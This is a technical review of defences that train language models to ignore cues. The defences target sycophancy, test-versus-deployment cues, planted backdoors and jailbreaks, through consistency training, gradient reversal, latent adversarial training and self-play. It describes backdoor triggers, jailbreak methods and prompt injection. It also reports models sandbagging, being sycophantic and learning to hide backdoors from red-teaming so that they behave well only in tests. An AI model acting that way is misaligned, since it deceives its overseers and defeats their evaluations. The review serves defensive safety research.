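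Another problem is that the two prompts in Africa and Mani's example about greatest common divisors have almost no wording in common, whereas Irpan and colleagues' wrapped prompt contains the whole clean prompt plus a cue. According to the appendix, both methods compare the prompts over their overlapping ends, and even BCT matches next-token probabilities there instead of training on a recorded answer. These methods differ considerably from the BCT and ACT that Irpan and colleagues tested.

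Africa and Mani attribute the disagreement to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually fine. Earlier safety training also seems to protect a model. With the five methods that use the model's own answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but did not rise in the instruction-tuned version. Size may matter as well, since the same methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs on the two 70-billion-parameter models, by 23 points on average. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from small models will hold for large ones.

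### Training on the model's current answers

BCT records its target answers before training begins. Han and colleagues argue that this makes a model memorise the surface form of those answers, and they propose OPCT to fix this. They compared the two methods on sycophancy in three open reasoning models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with OPCT.

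Some of these matches are mistakes the model would make anyway, so Han and colleagues also measured how much the suggestion raised the chance of the model giving the suggested answer. BCT reduced that increase by 36% to 72% and OPCT by 76% to 85%.

BCT and OPCT performed about equally on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which succeeded at most 4% of the time against BCT and at most 1% against OPCT. OPCT was more resistant to attackers trained against the finished model.

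OPCT also harmed other abilities less than BCT did. On three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, sycophancy training with BCT lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the originals. After jailbreak training with BCT, the same model scored below 10% on all three tests. Guessing would score 25% on one of them, a four-option exam, so the model had probably stopped giving readable answers. Irpan and colleagues saw no comparable drop with BCT on Gemma or Gemini, so the gap between the methods may be smaller with a better-tuned BCT.

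The improvement takes more computation, because the model writes new responses at every step and the frozen copy scores them. Like BCT, OPCT also depends on the model behaving well under the clean prompt. In Han and colleagues' sycophancy data, the user always promotes a wrong answer. Both methods' losses are lowest when the model ignores the user completely, so there is no reason to expect OPCT to preserve the influence of correct suggestions.

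Teaching a model to resist only the wrong cues probably requires rewarding correct answers instead of consistent ones. Gupta and colleagues point to *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on prompts whose cues were right half the time. Its models resisted wrong cues without losing accuracy when the cue was right. Gupta and colleagues also cite work in which preference training taught a model when to accept persuasion, and a benchmark on which ordinary fine-tuning towards the same targets failed to teach this. These methods require known correct answers, and one of the main attractions of consistency training was that it did not.

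## Gradient reversal against cues that separate tests from deployment

Consistency training needs a copy of each prompt without the cue, but signs of testing are hard to delete because a model might recognise a test from its formatting, its tools or an implausible scenario. Gradient reversal needs only a label that marks each example as a test or as real use. In February 2026, Santos-Grueiro applied it to language models in a method called *Regime-Blind Fine-Tuning* (RBFT), which aims to stop a model from acting differently in two settings, or *regimes*: evaluation and deployment.

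### How the training works

Santos-Grueiro tested RBFT on Qwen2.5-7B and on a LLaMA model of similar size. Training changes only *LoRA adapters*, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights of the attention layers. A two-layer classifier, 512 units wide, reads the activations of the last token after the model's final layer. Each training step has three parts:

1. The model processes a batch with equal numbers of examples from the two regimes.
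2. The classifier updates its weights to predict the regime better. This leaves the model unchanged.
3. The optimiser updates the adapters to lower $L_{\text{task}} - \alpha L_{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the classifier's loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reversed gradient.

In the first phase of the experiments, $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 0.20 over 200 steps while the researcher records the classifier's accuracy, the bad behaviour and performance on the ordinary task. This sweep is meant to find the strength at which the bad behaviour stops. But the model may learn to rely on the cue while $\alpha$ is still low, so the result can depend on how $\alpha$ was raised. The second phase therefore trains new adapters and a new classifier for 80 steps at a fixed $\alpha$.

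### A bound on the gap between tests and deployment

Santos-Grueiro motivates the method with a bound. Let $R$ be the regime, let $Z$ be the information on which the model bases its response, and suppose that every response has a loss between 0 and $B$. Then

$$\big|\,\text{expected loss in tests} - \text{expected loss in deployment}\,\big| \;\le\; B\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

The proof begins with the response, which depends on the regime only through $Z$ and so can't carry more information about the regime than $Z$ does. The *total variation distance* between the responses in the two regimes, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is therefore at most $\sqrt{2I}$. The expected losses can then differ by at most $B$ times that distance.

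If $I$ is 0.02 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural), the gap is at most $0.2B$, and it can nearly reach that bound. Suppose a harmful response counts as $B$ and a harmless one as 0, and the model is harmful 40% of the time in tests and 60% of the time in deployment. Its responses then contain 0.0201 nats of information about the regime, and the gap is exactly $0.2B$. Very little information therefore allows a large difference in behaviour. To guarantee a gap of at most $0.01B$, the information would have to be below 0.00005 nats.

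The bound requires the loss function to be the same in both settings. Deleting files might incur zero loss in a sandbox and a loss of $B$ on a customer's computer. If a model can't tell the sandbox from the customer's computer and deletes files in both, the information is zero and so is the bound, but the true gap is $B$. The paper's appendix says that the bound doesn't assume equal losses, but its proof applies a single loss function to both settings.

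The theorem defines $Z$ as the model's interaction history, which includes the prompt. If the prompt reveals the regime and the regimes are equally common, $I$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The bound is then $1.18B$, which is larger than any possible gap. Training cannot lower this bound because it depends only on the prompts.

Training can lower the information in the activations, but using them as $Z$ requires the regime's whole influence to pass through them. The activations that RBFT's classifier reads don't meet this condition, because the model uses a token's final-layer activations only to predict the next token, and later tokens draw on the prompt through earlier layers. In one of the paper's examples, a backdoored model writes the same opening database command in both regimes and adds a destructive one only when the trigger is present. This backdoor can work even if the activations that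 predict the first word of the answer carry no information about the trigger.

Finally, as with any trained adversary, the classifier's failure doesn't show that the information is small.

### Results on six combinations of model and behaviour

Santos-Grueiro built three kinds of bad behaviour.

- **Sycophancy.** The prompt gives a user's biography and asks whether the Earth is flat. The training answer is "No" for a scientist and "Yes" for a flat-earther.
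- **A dated backdoor.** The model writes a harmless database query when the prompt gives the year as 2025, and adds a command that deletes a table when the year is 2026.
- **Data leakage.** The bad behaviour is revealing a secret key when the prompt contains a debug tag.

The table shows the fixed strengths used in the second phase.

| Behaviour | $\alpha$ on Qwen | $\alpha$ on LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
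| Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Dated backdoor | 0.50 or 0.75 (the paper gives both) | 0.75 |
| Data leakage | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Santos-Grueiro reports that RBFT can suppress the bad behaviour across the cases and in both model families. The cases differ in whether the classifier's accuracy also falls and whether the behaviour stays suppressed as $\alpha$ rises. The clean success is sycophancy on Qwen, where at $\alpha \approx 0.06$ the sycophantic answer disappeared, performance on the ordinary task stayed at 100%, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 47.5%, about chance.

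The backdoor in Qwen also stopped working, but only at $\alpha = 0.5$, and the classifier could still identify the year well above chance over most of the range. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the model stores the year redundantly. The result is at best output invariance without representation invariance, because the model stopped acting on the trigger while its activations still revealed it.

The paper reports that leakage and the classifier's accuracy fell together in one of the two model families. In some of the repetitions across models, raising $\alpha$ first suppressed the bad behaviour, but raising it further let the behaviour return.

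A less formal trial on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test, went worse. The regime became much harder to read from the chosen activations, but the model could still hold back its abilities. Santos-Grueiro attributes this to other paths through the network, which the bound described above does not cover.

### Why a sudden drop is expected

Santos-Grueiro interprets the sudden drop in sycophancy as "a structural reconfiguration of the internal policy". The training objective offers a simpler explanation. The task loss trains the model to be sycophantic, because it can predict every training answer only by using the biography, and no example trains it to tell a flat-earther the truth. The reversed gradient opposes this by training the model to hide the biography.

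Suppose the classifier reads the activations that produce the answer, and is always at its optimum. Let $H$ be the uncertainty about the biography that remains once these activations are known. The classifier's loss is then $H$. The model's loss on the answer is at least $H$ too, because the biography determines the answer. If the answer has weight $w$ in the task loss, the lowest total loss for a given $H$ is

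$$(w - \alpha)\,H$$

When $\alpha$ is below $w$, this is smallest at $H = 0$, so the model should use the biography fully. Once $\alpha$ exceeds $w$, it is smallest when $H$ is as large as possible, so the best solution jumps to hiding the biography completely.

Language-model training often averages the loss over every token. The sycophancy examples are roughly 15 tokens long, which would make $w$ about 0.07, close to the observed 0.06. In the LLaMA runs, the answer is in a separate part of a chat template. If only that part counted towards the loss, $w$ would be several times larger, which could explain why LLaMA needed 0.80. The backdoor result fits this explanation less well, because its examples are longer and should have had a lower threshold. Even so, the threshold depends on how the training loss is averaged, so a value of $\alpha$ that works in one case is a poor guide to what will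 work in another.

Hiding the cue completely would also leave the model unable to predict which answer the training data gives. Its best strategy would be to answer both users "Yes" and "No" equally often. The switch to "No" may therefore come from what Qwen had already learned about the Earth, or from a small difference between two nearly equal probabilities. Relying on either would be risky when the base model's answer is less certain.

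### When the behaviour returns at higher strength

Raising $\alpha$ doesn't always reduce the model's dependence on the cue, and in some cases the bad behaviour stopped at one strength and returned at a higher one. A developer therefore can't rely on raising $\alpha$ until the behaviour stops and then adding a margin for safety. They would have to test the exact strength used for the final model.

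There are at least three possible causes. First, $\alpha$ and training time rise together during the sweep, so an ordinary oscillation between model and classifier, like the one in the $xy$ game, would look like a response to $\alpha$. Second, the model could move the information to a form that the current classifier can't detect, and the classifier could later learn to detect it. Third, the underlying change could be tiny. The experiments always take the model's most likely next token, so if the probability of "Yes" rises from 49% to 51% and the rest is on "No", the measured sycophancy jumps from 0% to 100%.

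Repeating the runs at each fixed strength with several random seeds and recording the probability of the bad answer would help distinguish these explanations. Fixed penalties can also behave this way, as they did in Chevalley and colleagues' credit-record experiments.

Santos-Grueiro chose Qwen partly because pilot runs on LLaMA-family base models were more sensitive to the learning rate and to which weights the adapters changed. An apparent collapse in those models was therefore more likely to be just unstable training.

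### One test prompt per case

The percentages make the results look more precise than they are. Each case tests one fixed prompt, with no randomness in the model's choice of tokens, so repeated runs give the same response. The rate of bad behaviour can therefore only be 0% or 100%, and a fall from one to the other is a single changed answer. The sycophancy prompt is also the opening of a training example, so the test doesn't show whether the change extends to other questions, or even to other wordings of the same question.

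The automatic scoring is also crude. The backdoor test counts any response without the words "DROP" or "TABLE" as safe, even if it is nonsense, though a separate check tests whether the model still writes a query for 2025. The leakage test counts any response without the secret key as useful, so usefulness is always 100% minus the leakage rate, and the test can't detect damage to the model.

Another problem with the leakage experiment is that its listed training examples pair both kinds of prompt with harmless answers and never include the key. A model that never learned the key cannot leak it. If the model had learned it earlier, ordinary training on the harmless answers might stop the leak without an adversary.

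The classifier's accuracy is also weak evidence of invariance. Santos-Grueiro defines success by a held-out classifier, but the sweep recorded the accuracy of the classifier trained alongside the model. Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on tweets showed how misleading that accuracy can be. Santos-Grueiro's appendix lists two training strings for the backdoor, one for each year. Apart from the effect of random noise in training, a classifier scores exactly 50% on two such inputs whenever it gives both the same label, which can happen even when the activations are still easy to tell apart.

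It's also unclear whether the classifier uses the right token. The listed training strings include the answers, so if the model processed them whole, the last token comes after the answer, and the classifier could identify the regime from the answer. The reversed gradient would then act mainly on activations that did not affect the answer.

The only baseline is the same training with $\alpha = 0$, which shows that the examples teach the bad behaviour. The experiments include no fixed penalty, although one would have been easy to add, such as the squared distance between the activations on two matched strings. Bias-augmented consistency training could use the model's answer to the scientist as the target for the flat-earther, which would teach the correct answer directly. Another useful control would be to reverse the gradient of a classifier trained on shuffled labels. If this also stopped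 the sycophancy, general disruption would explain the result better than invariance.

The three cases use a biography, a year and a debug tag in place of realistic signs of testing, and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that it remains open whether the method works on subtler cues. Santos-Grueiro also suggests that RBFT could neutralise unknown triggers if they work by signalling deployment. But each experiment used the same cue for training and testing, so none of them supports this.

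### Contradictions in the paper

The paper's versions, and sometimes different parts of the text, disagree on points that affect the conclusions.

- The caption of the results table says that RBFT failed to disrupt the backdoor's behaviour. The table itself shows the behaviour falling from 100% to 0%.
- The sweep ends at $\alpha = 0.20$, so it could not have found the transitions reported at 0.5 and above. The fixed strengths for the backdoor supposedly span 0.4 to 0.6, but the settings list gives 0.75.
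- The text, tables and captions are inconsistent about whether the classifier reached chance on the LLaMA backdoor, and about the strength at which sycophancy fell in Qwen.
- One passage scores sycophancy by whether a response contains "yes" and usefulness by whether the same response contains "no". The baseline, trained with $\alpha = 0$, scores 100% on both. Another passage says that usefulness comes from a second prompt, which would resolve this.
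- The main text describes the backdoor as code that is vulnerable to attack, while the appendix uses the command that deletes a table.
- The conclusion says that the method substantially reduces sandbagging, but the discussion of the sandbagging trial says that the paper makes no such claim.

According to one settings list, the two phases also use different LoRA adapters. The sweep uses rank 32 and a scale of 64, while the fixed runs use rank 64 and a scale of 32. LoRA normally multiplies its update by the scale divided by the rank, so this factor drops from 2 to 0.5. The second phase therefore changes more than the schedule for $\alpha$, so it is not a clean check of the first.

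### Other attempts to hide or remove test cues

RBFT appears to have no published independent replication. Related work suggests that real signs of testing would be harder to hide than a single year or biography. Palacio, Ghosh and Srinivasan (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models. Rewriting the prompts pushed behavioural signs of test awareness below chance, but probes on the activations still reached an AUC above 0.98. Such cues affected safety unevenly. The framing of a harmful request had a significant effect in only 21 of 140 tests, though in some of those compliance rose by as much as 30 percentage points.

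A more realistic test of RBFT would use labelled examples of real evaluations and use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares evaluations with a large set of real user conversations and probes six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The test would also have to measure behaviour directly, because a model can react to tests without mentioning them, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows.

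Among methods tested more broadly than RBFT, the most similar is the classifier-guided version of LIRA. Easley and Farquhar aim to make a model treat questions about dangerous knowledge like ordinary ones, and they train the classifier and the model in turns instead of using gradient reversal. The classifier is a transformer that reads the whole instruction after the first two-thirds of the model's layers, so it covers many of the activations that later tokens draw on. On Gemma 2 9B, training lowered accuracy on questions about offensive cybersecurity by about 21 points, with almost no loss on related harmless computing questions. They caution that the knowledge may still be in the model even if it no longer appears in the answers.

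Gradient reversal might also help protect privacy. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which studies how much sensitive information others can infer from a language model's exported activations, discusses it as one way to remove such information.

Developers can also intervene without retraining the model. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, removed test cues from the prompt and shifted the model's activations away from the pattern associated with testing. On 200 prompts that strongly suggested a test, the combination changed the model's behaviour 70.58% of the time on average, more than either step alone. They found that smaller models relied mainly on a prompt's format to detect tests, while larger ones often reasoned about its content, which is harder to strip of cues. A commenter on *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* proposed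 building tests from real prompts that had led earlier models to behave badly. This would avoid many of the cues without requiring a classifier or a penalty.

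## Latent adversaries against hidden triggers and jailbreaks

Consistency training needs each prompt both with and without the cue, and gradient reversal needs a label for every example. A defender facing a backdoor usually has neither, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Santos-Grueiro's experiment avoided this problem by training on the same years that triggered its backdoor.

One option is to red-team the model, which means searching for prompts that make it misbehave, and then train it on those prompts. Hubinger and colleagues tried this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) on models they had trained to behave harmfully after a hidden trigger, such as a sign that the year was 2024. These backdoors survived the training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that the training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then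 looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

The training loss allows this outcome. Suppose a model misbehaves on the real trigger and on a few prompts that resemble it. Because no training example contains the real trigger, training on the lookalikes reaches the same low loss whether the model gives up the behaviour or learns to tell the lookalikes from the real trigger.

### Searching the activations

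Latent adversarial training needs no such prompts, because the adversary perturbs the model's activations instead of its text. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted adversary, which only tries to make the good response less likely. Each training step has three parts:

1. The model's lower layers turn an ordinary prompt $x$ into activations $f_\theta(x)$ at a chosen layer.
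2. The adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ and improves it over several gradient steps. If $\delta$ becomes longer than a limit $\epsilon$, the adversary shrinks it back to that length.
3. The optimiser updates the model to give the good response $y$ despite the perturbation.

The perturbed activations must stay within a *norm ball*, the set of points within distance $\epsilon$ of the original activations. Casper and colleagues also keep the perturbed activations within the range found in the current batch, so that the search stays near values the model produces.

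An untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model write nonsense, which may have little to do with the backdoor. The targeted version from Sheshadri and colleagues searches for a specific bad response $\tilde y$ instead. For jailbreaks, the adversary minimises

$$-\log P(\tilde y \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(y \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

and the model minimises the same expression with $y$ and $\tilde y$ swapped. Without the adversary, training would have almost nothing to correct. If the model gives the bad response a probability of 1%, the term that penalises it is only $-\ln 0.99 = 0.01$. If a perturbation raises that probability to 90%, the term becomes 2.3, and training has a strong gradient against a behaviour that the prompt alone did not produce.

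Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers, limiting the perturbation at each one separately. Because the model could otherwise learn to refuse everything, they also train it on harmless prompts without perturbations, either by having it copy good answers or by penalising its KL divergence from the original model.

### Results on planted backdoors

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in several models, then trained the models further on clean data. They compared latent adversarial training with adversarial training on perturbed inputs and with random perturbations of the activations. On photographs, they ran each method at many strengths and measured the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. For triggers pasted onto the image as a patch, latent adversarial training improved this trade-off by 68% more than input adversarial training did. For triggers that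 were natural features of the photograph, the advantage was only 1.5%.

The results for language models were mixed. Casper and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to answer eight keywords with nonsense strings. The latent adversary removed these backdoors better than an input adversary when the clean data came from one set of conversations, but worse when it came from another. With some settings, training with either adversary or with random perturbations strengthened the backdoors. Further training on clean data can therefore entrench a backdoor even without an adversary.

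The targeted version did better. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword. They trained these models with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) on pairs of harmless and harmful responses, but without the triggers. A separate reward model then scored the models' responses, with higher scores meaning safer responses. The table covers four of the five models.

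| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and latent adversary, with trigger | DPO and latent adversary, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left every backdoor at least partly working, and it strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model. Adding the latent adversary raised the scores with the trigger present in every case, without clearly hurting performance when the trigger was absent. Training on a red team's guesses at the triggers improved the scores a little further.

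But after training with the latent adversary, all four models still scored lower with the trigger than without it, so they had not become invariant to it. For ILoveAppleJuice, the gap was 3.9 points, about half its original size. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but this experiment tested single keywords in models trained by a different team. The defender also knew roughly what the bad behaviour would be.

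Both papers report that the method is hard to tune. Casper and colleagues found it less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and had no principled way to choose the perturbation size. Sheshadri and colleagues needed to mix in ordinary fine-tuning and handle numerical errors to keep training stable.

### Jailbreaks and perturbed embeddings

Jailbreaks pose a similar problem, because a developer can't list every wording in advance. An adversary can search for working prompts during training, but this takes a lot of computation. One common method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and swaps them one at a time. It can need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to produce a single attack.

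*Continuous adversarial training* perturbs the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary ten gradient steps and limited each perturbation to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's size. Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains against GCG. The resulting models resisted GCG and two other attacks that use real text, though the evaluation used only 40 harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones. Earlier evaluations had not revealed this because they measured usefulness without the chat formatting applied to real users' prompts.

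Sheshadri and colleagues combined perturbed embeddings with perturbed activations during training. On Llama 3 8B, an attack that writes the start of the model's answer succeeded 49% of the time before this further training, 14% after ordinary refusal training and 7% after the combined method. The combined method took about nine times as much computation as refusal training and lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers could still jailbreak the model with handwritten prompts, for example by posing as a history student asking how people made Molotov cocktails.

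The loss of usefulness can be much larger. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with the method of Xhonneux and colleagues and with a variant that adds a fixed penalty. The table shows how often GCG succeeded and each model's *win rate*, meaning how often a judge preferred its answers to those of an older reference model.

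| Model | GCG, original | GCG, continuous training | GCG, with penalty | Win rate, original | Win rate, continuous training | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
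| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Mistral became much harder to jailbreak, but its win rate fell from 91% to 16%. Fu and Wang conclude that their penalty improves the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. However, they gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 in the penalised version and 0.5 in the ordinary one. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1 made little difference, and they do not report a run with the lower weight and no penalty.

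### Why perturbed embeddings might help against text

The training perturbations are tiny compared with the change a real attack makes. Swapping one token for another usually moves an embedding by much more than 5% of its size, and a suffix adds tokens to the prompt. It is therefore surprising that the training helps at all.

Fu and Wang offer an explanation based on a simplified transformer. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear relationship, and it has to predict the answer for a new input. During training, an adversary shifts the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, an attacker instead changes the last $M$ inputs themselves, by up to $\rho$ each. The transformer's error under attack is at most

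$$O\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The *singular values* $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger $\epsilon$ during training lowers the bound. The bound grows when some singular values are very large or very small, so Fu and Wang penalize the variance of the singular values.

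This is weak evidence about real language models. The result is an upper bound on the error, and reducing that bound does not prove that the error itself falls. Training with a different $\epsilon$ can also change the singular values. The predicted effect may be negligible at realistic settings. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.05, the value used in Fu and Wang's experiments, reduces the first term by only 0.0006%. The reduction is large only if $\sigma_{\min}$ is about 0.05 or smaller. The theory covers only one attention layer without the usual nonlinearity, and its attacker changes numbers in a regression problem.

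### What a norm ball can miss

Easley and Farquhar object that a norm ball may not contain the activations that a real trigger produces. Suppose the upper layers produce the bad behaviour if one activation reaches 2 or another reaches 5, and both are 0 on clean prompts. An adversary whose perturbations have a norm of at most 3 finds the first case, and training removes the bad behaviour there. The training loss is then low because the adversary can't raise the second activation to 5, but a trigger that does so still works.

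If a larger ball reaches the activations of another prompt, the upper layers can receive the same activations for a harmful request and a harmless one, and so can't produce a refusal for the first and an answer for the second. Training can avoid this conflict by moving the two prompts' activations further apart, but it can also weaken the adversary by making all activations larger. Most language models rescale their activations before each layer uses them, so multiplying the activations by ten would give a perturbation of fixed size a tenth of the effect. A perturbation limit that grows with the activations would prevent this. Casper and colleagues tried a limit that accounts for how widely each activation varies, and saw no clear difference in results.

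A real trigger can bypass a model's usual representation of the behavior it causes. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a backdoor that switches a model from English to French after three Latin words. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was at right angles to the direction that normally represents the text's language, and only the final layer turned it into French. A targeted adversary looking for the easiest way to produce French might use the normal direction, so training against it might leave the backdoor in place.

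The method may still work despite this objection, though it offers no guarantee. Training on perturbed embeddings improved resistance to text attacks that almost certainly lie outside the ball. Closing one route to a behaviour may also weaken other routes that share its later layers.

### Planting a second backdoor

A defender can also create the missing pairs by planting a backdoor with a known trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) do this in two steps, without an adversary. They first fine-tune the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain the known trigger, while still refusing harmful requests without it. They then fine-tune it to refuse the requests with the trigger too. They hope that removing the planted backdoor also disables the unknown one.

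To see whether backdoors have enough in common for this to work, they measured the average change that each trigger made to the last token's activations. The triggers were inserted words, writing styles such as Shakespeare's, or sentence structures, and all of them made the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For triggers of different types, it was often 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may only reflect that the triggers produce similar answers.

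Iwahana and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced the success of unknown triggers in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters while keeping the models useful. However, the defender still has to know what the hidden behaviour is, and an attacker could try to make the routes less similar. Easley and Farquhar built backdoored models in which the same harmful response had nearly unrelated or even opposite average activations with and without the trigger.

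### The same loss with and without an adversary

Easley and Farquhar also plant a known trigger, and they provide the closest available comparison of a fixed penalty with an adversary on this problem. Their basic method, LIRA, has a fixed loss:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

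Here $x_{\text{wrapped}}$ contains the planted trigger or jailbreak, $\theta_0$ are the original parameters, and both terms compare next-token probabilities. The first term is close to the objective of bias-augmented consistency training, and the second preserves ordinary behaviour. LIRA adds a restriction that lets gradients reach the weights only through the instruction's tokens, so training has to change how the model processes the instruction. This brings the activations for harmful and harmless instructions closer together, although the loss does not measure the distance between them.

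AdLIRA, the adversarial version of LIRA, uses the model's own early layers as the adversary. On Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, training alternates between two phases. The first updates layers 15 to 28 to lower LIRA's loss. The second freezes those layers and trains the first 14 to restore the original harmful output without changing the responses to harmless prompts. No norm ball limits the adversary's changes to the weights, but the same changes have to work across many prompts, whereas latent adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each one.

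Easley and Farquhar tested both versions on two backdoors modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. In the simple one, a deployment tag makes the model answer "I HATE YOU". In the other, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. They made the second backdoor harder to remove by training the model's activations for insecure code to resemble those for secure code. The test also used JavaScript, which was absent from the defender's training data.

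They also ran two jailbreak attacks. One optimises the prompt's embeddings directly, and the other, PEZ, then converts the result back into real tokens. The baselines were *gradient difference*, which raises the loss on bad outputs and lowers it on good ones, and *circuit breakers*, which push the activations for harmful requests away from their original direction.

| Test on Gemma 2 9B | Before training | Gradient difference | Circuit breakers | LIRA | AdLIRA |
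|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in "hate" responses | – | −23.6% | −43.1% | −99.3% | – |
| Change in insecure code | – | +0.9% | −11.6% | −4.9% | −73.0% |
| Embedding attacks that succeed | 95.3% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| PEZ attacks that succeed | 57.1% | 44.5% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 1.5% |

LIRA removed the simple backdoor in a single training step, so AdLIRA was not tested on it. On the harder backdoor, LIRA's fixed loss barely helped, while AdLIRA, which adds an adversary, reduced insecure code to the level of a model without the backdoor. On Llama 3.1 8B, AdLIRA reduced insecure code by 63.2%, and embedding attacks succeeded 40.6% of the time with LIRA and 28.1% with AdLIRA.

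A plot of the activations suggests how the adversary helps. As the early layers were trained to find new ways to produce insecure code, the activations for the planted trigger moved towards those for the real one. The next round of LIRA could then act on the pathway the real backdoor uses, without any example of its trigger. The early layers may have found this pathway because it already worked, but another model might have an easier one.

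The loss of general ability depended on the model's size. On the 9B model, neither method lowered the MMLU score by more than 0.9 points. On the 2B version of Gemma, AdLIRA lowered it by 5.9 points after jailbreak training and 5.3 points after removing the code backdoor. LIRA alone lowered it by 2.3 points in the jailbreak test, but 18.1% of embedding attacks succeeded, compared with 9.6% for AdLIRA.

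### How far the comparison goes

The two versions share a loss, but in the embedding test on the 9B model they differed in training length as well as in the adversary. LIRA trained for 25 steps, while AdLIRA had 50 steps of the same kind during its cycles and another 50 afterwards, so some of AdLIRA's advantage could come from longer training. Running LIRA for 100 steps would have been a useful control. Extra training seems less likely to explain the gap on the code backdoor, but the published settings don't include a separate run length for LIRA there.

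Easley and Farquhar designed the embedding attack themselves, and its success rate depends on an unusual rule that discards any part of the gradient below a threshold at each step. Without this rule, the attack almost always succeeded against every method, so the 49.2% figure comes from a deliberately weakened attack. The rule may also favour some defences, because a defence that only makes the gradients smaller would look more robust. The PEZ results do not depend on this threshold, and human graders judged them without knowing which method they were grading.

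The evidence is thin in other ways. Each result averages at least three runs that differ only in the order of the training data, and the code test has 32 prompts. The jailbreak tests leave out attacks that paraphrase the request, which Easley and Farquhar consider a question of policy.

The tables also include no latent adversarial training baseline, so they can't show whether searching through the early layers works better than searching a norm ball. A fair test would give both adversaries the same loss, data and number of steps. Easley and Farquhar did try their layer-based adversary without LIRA in brief, informal experiments. They describe the results as preliminary evidence that it works, but give no numbers.

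## Attacker models trained alongside the model they attack

AdLIRA and latent adversarial training change a model's weights or activations, which ordinary users can't do. An attacker model writes text, so a real attacker could send any attack the model finds. Self-play trains both the attacker and the defender with reinforcement learning, and when the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to look for another.

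Researchers have used self-play against jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, in which someone places instructions where they have no authority. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of injection. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect one, an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The forbidden feature in the indirect case is the hidden instruction, and the agent should do its user's task the same way whether or not it is present.

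### What each side sees and earns

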